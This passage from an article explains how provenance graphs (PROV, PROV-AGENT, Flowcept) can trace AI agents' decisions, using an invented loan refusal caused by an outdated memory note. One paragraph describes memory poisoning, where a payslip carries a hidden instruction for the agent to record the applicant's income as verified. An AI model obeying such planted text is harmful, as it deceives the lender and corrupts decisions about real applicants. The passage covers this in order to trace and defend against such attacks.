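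Templates could still work if each covered a kind of step, such as "an agent called a tool", instead of a pipeline stage. The software would fill in a new copy each time the agent called a tool, and shared identifiers would join the copies into one graph.

### Recording prompts, model calls and tools

*PROV-AGENT*, by a team from the Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories in the United States, takes a similar approach with classes. It extends PROV using terms from the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools and data. These are the main classes:

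| Class | PROV type | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| `AIAgent` | Agent | The AI agent |
| `AgentTool` | Activity | One run of a tool |
| `AIModelInvocation` | Activity | One call to a model |
| `Prompt` | Entity | What the software sent to the model |
| `ResponseData` | Entity | What the model sent back |
| `AIModel` | Entity | The model's name, provider and settings |
| `DomainData` | Entity | The data the task is about, such as a credit file |

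PROV's ordinary relations connect an agent's model calls and tool runs to their inputs and outputs. A model call uses a prompt and a model and generates a response, which is attributed to the AI agent. The relation `wasInformedBy` links a tool run to the model calls it relied on. Steps that involve no AI go into the same graph, so a query can trace an agent's decision back to the raw data. Some agent frameworks already log prompts and responses, but usually separately from the rest of the workflow.

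To record an agent's work with Flowcept, an open-source program, a programmer adds one line of code, called a decorator, above each tool and sends model calls through a wrapper. Flowcept records the inputs and outputs of those tools, and every prompt and response, in whatever order they occur. Calls to a tool without the decorator would be missing from the record. The first version stores only an identifier and a name for each agent, although the design allows for recording the versions of the agent's tools. A lender would need those versions, because a change to the tool that fetches credit files could change decisions even if the model stayed the same.

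The team tried the system on a workflow for 3D-printing metal parts. For each layer, sensors take readings, a physics model predicts the effects of several control settings, and another program scores them. An AI agent using GPT-4o then picks a setting. Each choice feeds into the next, and a part can have thousands of layers, so an early mistake could affect many later layers. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so the team used a workflow that imitated the real one.

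The evaluation consists of five example queries. One finds the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, and another traces faulty data back to its origin and forward to everything it affected. These are also the right queries for a lender. The evaluation shows only that the design can work, because the team did not measure how complete the traces were or how much the recording slowed the work.

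One of the five queries is for "the reasoning behind the decision" and returns the model's response, although the reasons given in a response may not be what led the model to its answer.

### Building a graph from ordinary logs

A lender may already monitor its software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for following a request through several programs. OpenTelemetry also uses the word "trace", but its traces consist of spans. A span records one operation, with its start time, end time and any details the programmer attached. It can also include a reference to the larger operation it belongs to, so a trace resembles a timed outline of the run.

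For a loan enquiry, the spans might show that the agent fetched a credit file at 10:00 and recommended refusal at 10:02. They would not show whether the second step received the file unless someone had logged its inputs. PROV was designed to record that connection explicitly. Spans are better for finding which step was slow or crashed. A lender that already has them could convert them to PROV if they contain enough detail.

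According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), software that converts an agent's log into a provenance graph often has to split a single log entry and link the parts. The entry may contain a tool call, its arguments and its result, but in the graph the call is an activity and the result is an entity.

*AgentTrails* (2026) describes a system that builds provenance graphs from raw agent logs. It infers links between steps from clues such as file names, web addresses and values that appear in one step's output and a later step's input. It can also merge the graphs of several runs to show where they agree and diverge. A lender could use this to find the few enquiries in which the agent never opened a credit file. The links are partly guesswork, however, because a figure such as 702 that appears in two steps may be the same FICO score or a coincidence. A lender that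 can add recording to its own tools should do that instead.

### Influence and evidential support

Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works on recording what AI agents do. They started from 15 known works, including *PROV-DM*, and followed citations in both directions. From these they derived nine relations that a record of an agent's run should be able to express, and compared each with PROV.

| Relation | Meaning | Closest PROV relation | Status |
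|---|---|---|---|
| Use | A step received an item | `used` | Inherited |
| Generate | A step produced an item | `wasGeneratedBy` | Inherited |
| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | `wasDerivedFrom` | Inherited |
| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without an item or an earlier step | `used` | Specialised |
| Trigger | Something made a step happen at all | `wasInformedBy` | Specialised |
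| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | `wasRevisionOf` | Specialised |
| Invalidate | Later evidence made an item unusable, but its record remains | `wasInvalidatedBy` | Specialised |
| Support | An item's content gives good grounds for a claim or step | None | New |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | None | New |

The specialised relations are stronger claims than their PROV counterparts. For instance, an agent may use ten documents in a step that depends on only one of them. Derive differs slightly from the PROV relation it is inherited from, although Wang and colleagues say that they kept its meaning unchanged. They let derivations chain, so that a summary of a summary derives from the original, and PROV has no such rule.

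Support and Contradict are new because PROV describes how things came about and doesn't compare their contents. A bank statement showing a balance of zero contradicts a note that the same account held $5,000 that day, even if no program opened both. Likewise, a document can support a claim even if the agent never read it. Someone has to read the two texts and judge whether one supports or contradicts the other, using a standard set in advance for how strong the grounds must be. For a loan refusal, that standard would have to include the lender's policy, since one late payment might justify refusal at one bank but not at another.

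A lender can still store such judgements in PROV, by recording each comparison as an activity that used both texts and generated a verdict.

The separation matters because a tool's output can change a decision without justifying it. Suppose an income-checking tool times out and the agent recommends refusal. The agent used the error message. If it recommends approval when the tool works, the refusal also depended on the error. But a timeout is not evidence about the applicant's income, so it does not support the refusal. A record with only PROV's `used` relation would look the same if the tool had found that the applicant was unemployed.

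The nine relations also differ in how they can be established. Software can log Use and Generate directly. Establishing Depend-on requires rerunning the step with something changed, or tracking how information flows through the system. For Support, the record may contain a judgement by a person or another model, or only the agent's own assertion. Wang and colleagues call the agent's assertion "declared" and treat it as the weakest evidence, because an agent can cite a document that does not support its claim.

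They therefore advise that organisations that expect audits should log each step, then spend the rest of their budget on being able to rerun steps and on a procedure for judging support. Logging every word the model produces would cost more and provide neither. This is good advice for a lender, because applicants are far more likely to ask whether a debt counted against them than to ask about individual words in the model's output.

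### An outdated credit file in memory

The following case is invented. In January, a lender stores a copy of an applicant's credit file that lists a $2,400 default. On 14 February the credit agency corrects the file, because the default belongs to someone else. On 2 March the applicant asks about a loan. The lender's loan agent passes the enquiry to a file agent, which reads the January copy and saves a one-line note. On 20 May the applicant applies, and the loan agent reads the note and recommends refusal.

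A shortened trace might look like this, with `pa:` marking the classes from *PROV-AGENT*:

```
// 2 March: the enquiry
entity(ex:credit_file/77, [prov:type='pa:DomainData',
       ex:file_date="2026-01-10"])
activity(ex:summarise/1, 2026-03-02T10:00:00, 2026-03-02T10:00:04,
         [prov:type='pa:AgentTool'])
used(ex:summarise/1, ex:credit_file/77, -)
wasInformedBy(ex:summarise/1, ex:model_call/1)
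wasAssociatedWith(ex:summarise/1, ex:file_agent, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:file_agent, ex:loan_agent, ex:summarise/1)
entity(ex:note/77, [prov:type='pa:DomainData',
       ex:text="Has an unpaid default of $2,400"])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:note/77, ex:summarise/1, -)

// 20 May: the application
activity(ex:recommend/2, 2026-05-20T14:30:00, 2026-05-20T14:30:09,
         [prov:type='pa:AgentTool'])
used(ex:recommend/2, ex:application/77, -)
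used(ex:recommend/2, ex:note/77, -)
wasInformedBy(ex:recommend/2, ex:model_call/2)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:recommend/2, ex:loan_agent, -)
entity(ex:recommendation/2, [prov:type='pa:DomainData',
       ex:result="refuse"])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:recommendation/2, ex:recommend/2, -)
```

The note has the general label `pa:DomainData` because the model has no separate class for memory. A lender should add one so that it can search for every decision that relied on memory.

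The trace shows that the recommendation used a note from March, that the note came from a file dated 10 January, and that nobody fetched a newer file in May. If each conversation had a separate log, the May log would show only a note with no source. Wang and colleagues recommend storing the information's source, date and author, and how the agent transformed it, whenever the agent writes to memory. None of the memory systems they reviewed fully handled conflicts between old and new information.

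The trace does not show that the file was wrong. The file's age is a reason for caution, but many four-month-old files are still accurate, and the lender would learn about the correction only from the agency or the applicant. The trace also does not show whether the note summarizes the file fairly. If the January file said that the borrower had since repaid the default, the word "unpaid" would be the file agent's mistake. The note would then be derived from the file but not supported by it.

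The trace also doesn't show whether the note made any difference. The loan agent may have recommended refusal because the applicant's income was too low. The lender could test this by rerunning the May step with a corrected note. Deleting the note would be a worse test, because the agent might then fetch the January file itself. The same prompt can produce different answers, so the lender should run both versions repeatedly. If the agent recommended refusal in 18 of 20 runs with the old note and in 3 of 20 with the corrected one, the error probably caused the original recommendation. This test works only while the lender can still run the same model, which an outside supplier may withdraw.

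The same uncertainty applies when assigning blame. The trace records that the file agent wrote the note on the loan agent's behalf, but only a rerun can establish whether the file agent's work changed the outcome.

Once the lender knows about the error, it can search the trace forward from the note to find every recommendation that used it and every later note based on it. The lender then has to mark the note as unusable. PROV's `wasInvalidatedBy` would mean that the note had ceased to exist, for example because someone deleted it. The Invalidate relation instead keeps the note on record with a warning, which suits a lender that may have to show what its agent relied on.

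The same search would help after an attack. Wang and colleagues review studies showing that attackers can plant false information in an agent's memory through web pages, documents or ordinary conversation. An applicant could, for example, upload a payslip containing a hidden instruction to note that the applicant's income was already verified. The note might look harmless months later, but a trace would link it to the payslip the applicant supplied.

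### What current systems and tests leave out

Wang and colleagues identify three gaps. The first is that few systems record detailed provenance and use it for more than one purpose. Some check whether sources support claims, some block unsafe tool calls and some help to locate failures. The evidence for this gap is limited, because the survey's main comparison lists only one primary use for each system.

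The second gap is that no benchmark in their 25-entry catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence and tools through memory to the final action and any repair. Existing benchmarks might test whether an agent remembers a fact, for example, but not whether it can trace that fact to a source or stop using it once it is out of date. Closing the gap requires runs with correctly labelled relations, not more tasks of the same kind. Those labels are hard to produce because two careful people can disagree about which documents a step depended on.

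The third gap is that the descriptions of the systems Wang and colleagues compared do not mention protection against later tampering with a trace. Some systems may still have it, and a lender could add the hashes and signatures that work for any PROV record.

Of the survey's 71 works, 17 had not been peer reviewed, and these are concentrated in areas such as monitoring and runtime controls, where the gaps seem largest. The same researchers chose and rated the works without an independent check, so systems that fill some of these gaps may exist outside the survey.

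### Technical standards for AI logs

Two standards are meant to help companies meet the AI Act's logging duties. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in AI systems generally. The European draft prEN 18229-1, published as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), refers to it and connects it to the Act. If the EU formally cites the finished European standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act.

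Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, already refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still lists the European version as a final draft.

Several parts of the earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), would suit the case of the outdated credit file. It lists possible sources of log entries, including decisions that one AI system hands to another and the use of stored or external data, which would cover the note and the January file. It also lists "user redress" among the aims that can guide logging. Most importantly, it requires logs to make related events traceable to one another, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and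 technically feasible.

That condition leaves companies a lot of discretion. A company could decide that reading from memory was low risk and leave it out of the log, although it would have to explain and justify its criteria in the system's technical documentation. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists the information that logs must capture. Much of it concerns errors, such as error codes, failed operations and attempts to recover. The invented case involved no such errors, because every tool worked and the agent produced a clear recommendation from a false note.

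The 2025 draft does not require PROV, because it has no normative references (other standards that users must follow to comply with it). Its example data structure is also optional. A lender could meet the standard with PROV, OpenTelemetry spans or an ordinary database. PROV's advantage is that its links already express the traceability the draft specifies.

### What the applicant could learn

From the trace, the lender could fill in a fixed sentence like this one:

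> Our software recommended refusing your application. It used a note from 2 March saying that you had an unpaid default of $2,400. The note came from a copy of your credit file dated 10 January.

The applicant would know what to dispute. An explanation listing only "your application and our records" would also be true, but it would hide the mistake. But the lender would need the rerun or a human reviewer's own recorded reasons before naming the default as a principal reason for refusal.

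If the GDPR applied, the applicant could also ask for a copy of the note and have it corrected, because the note is personal data. Correcting the agency's file in February did not change the lender's copy or the note. A lender whose agents keep memories therefore needs links from each source to every note based on it. Without them, it could correct the credit file and still refuse the applicant because of the old default.
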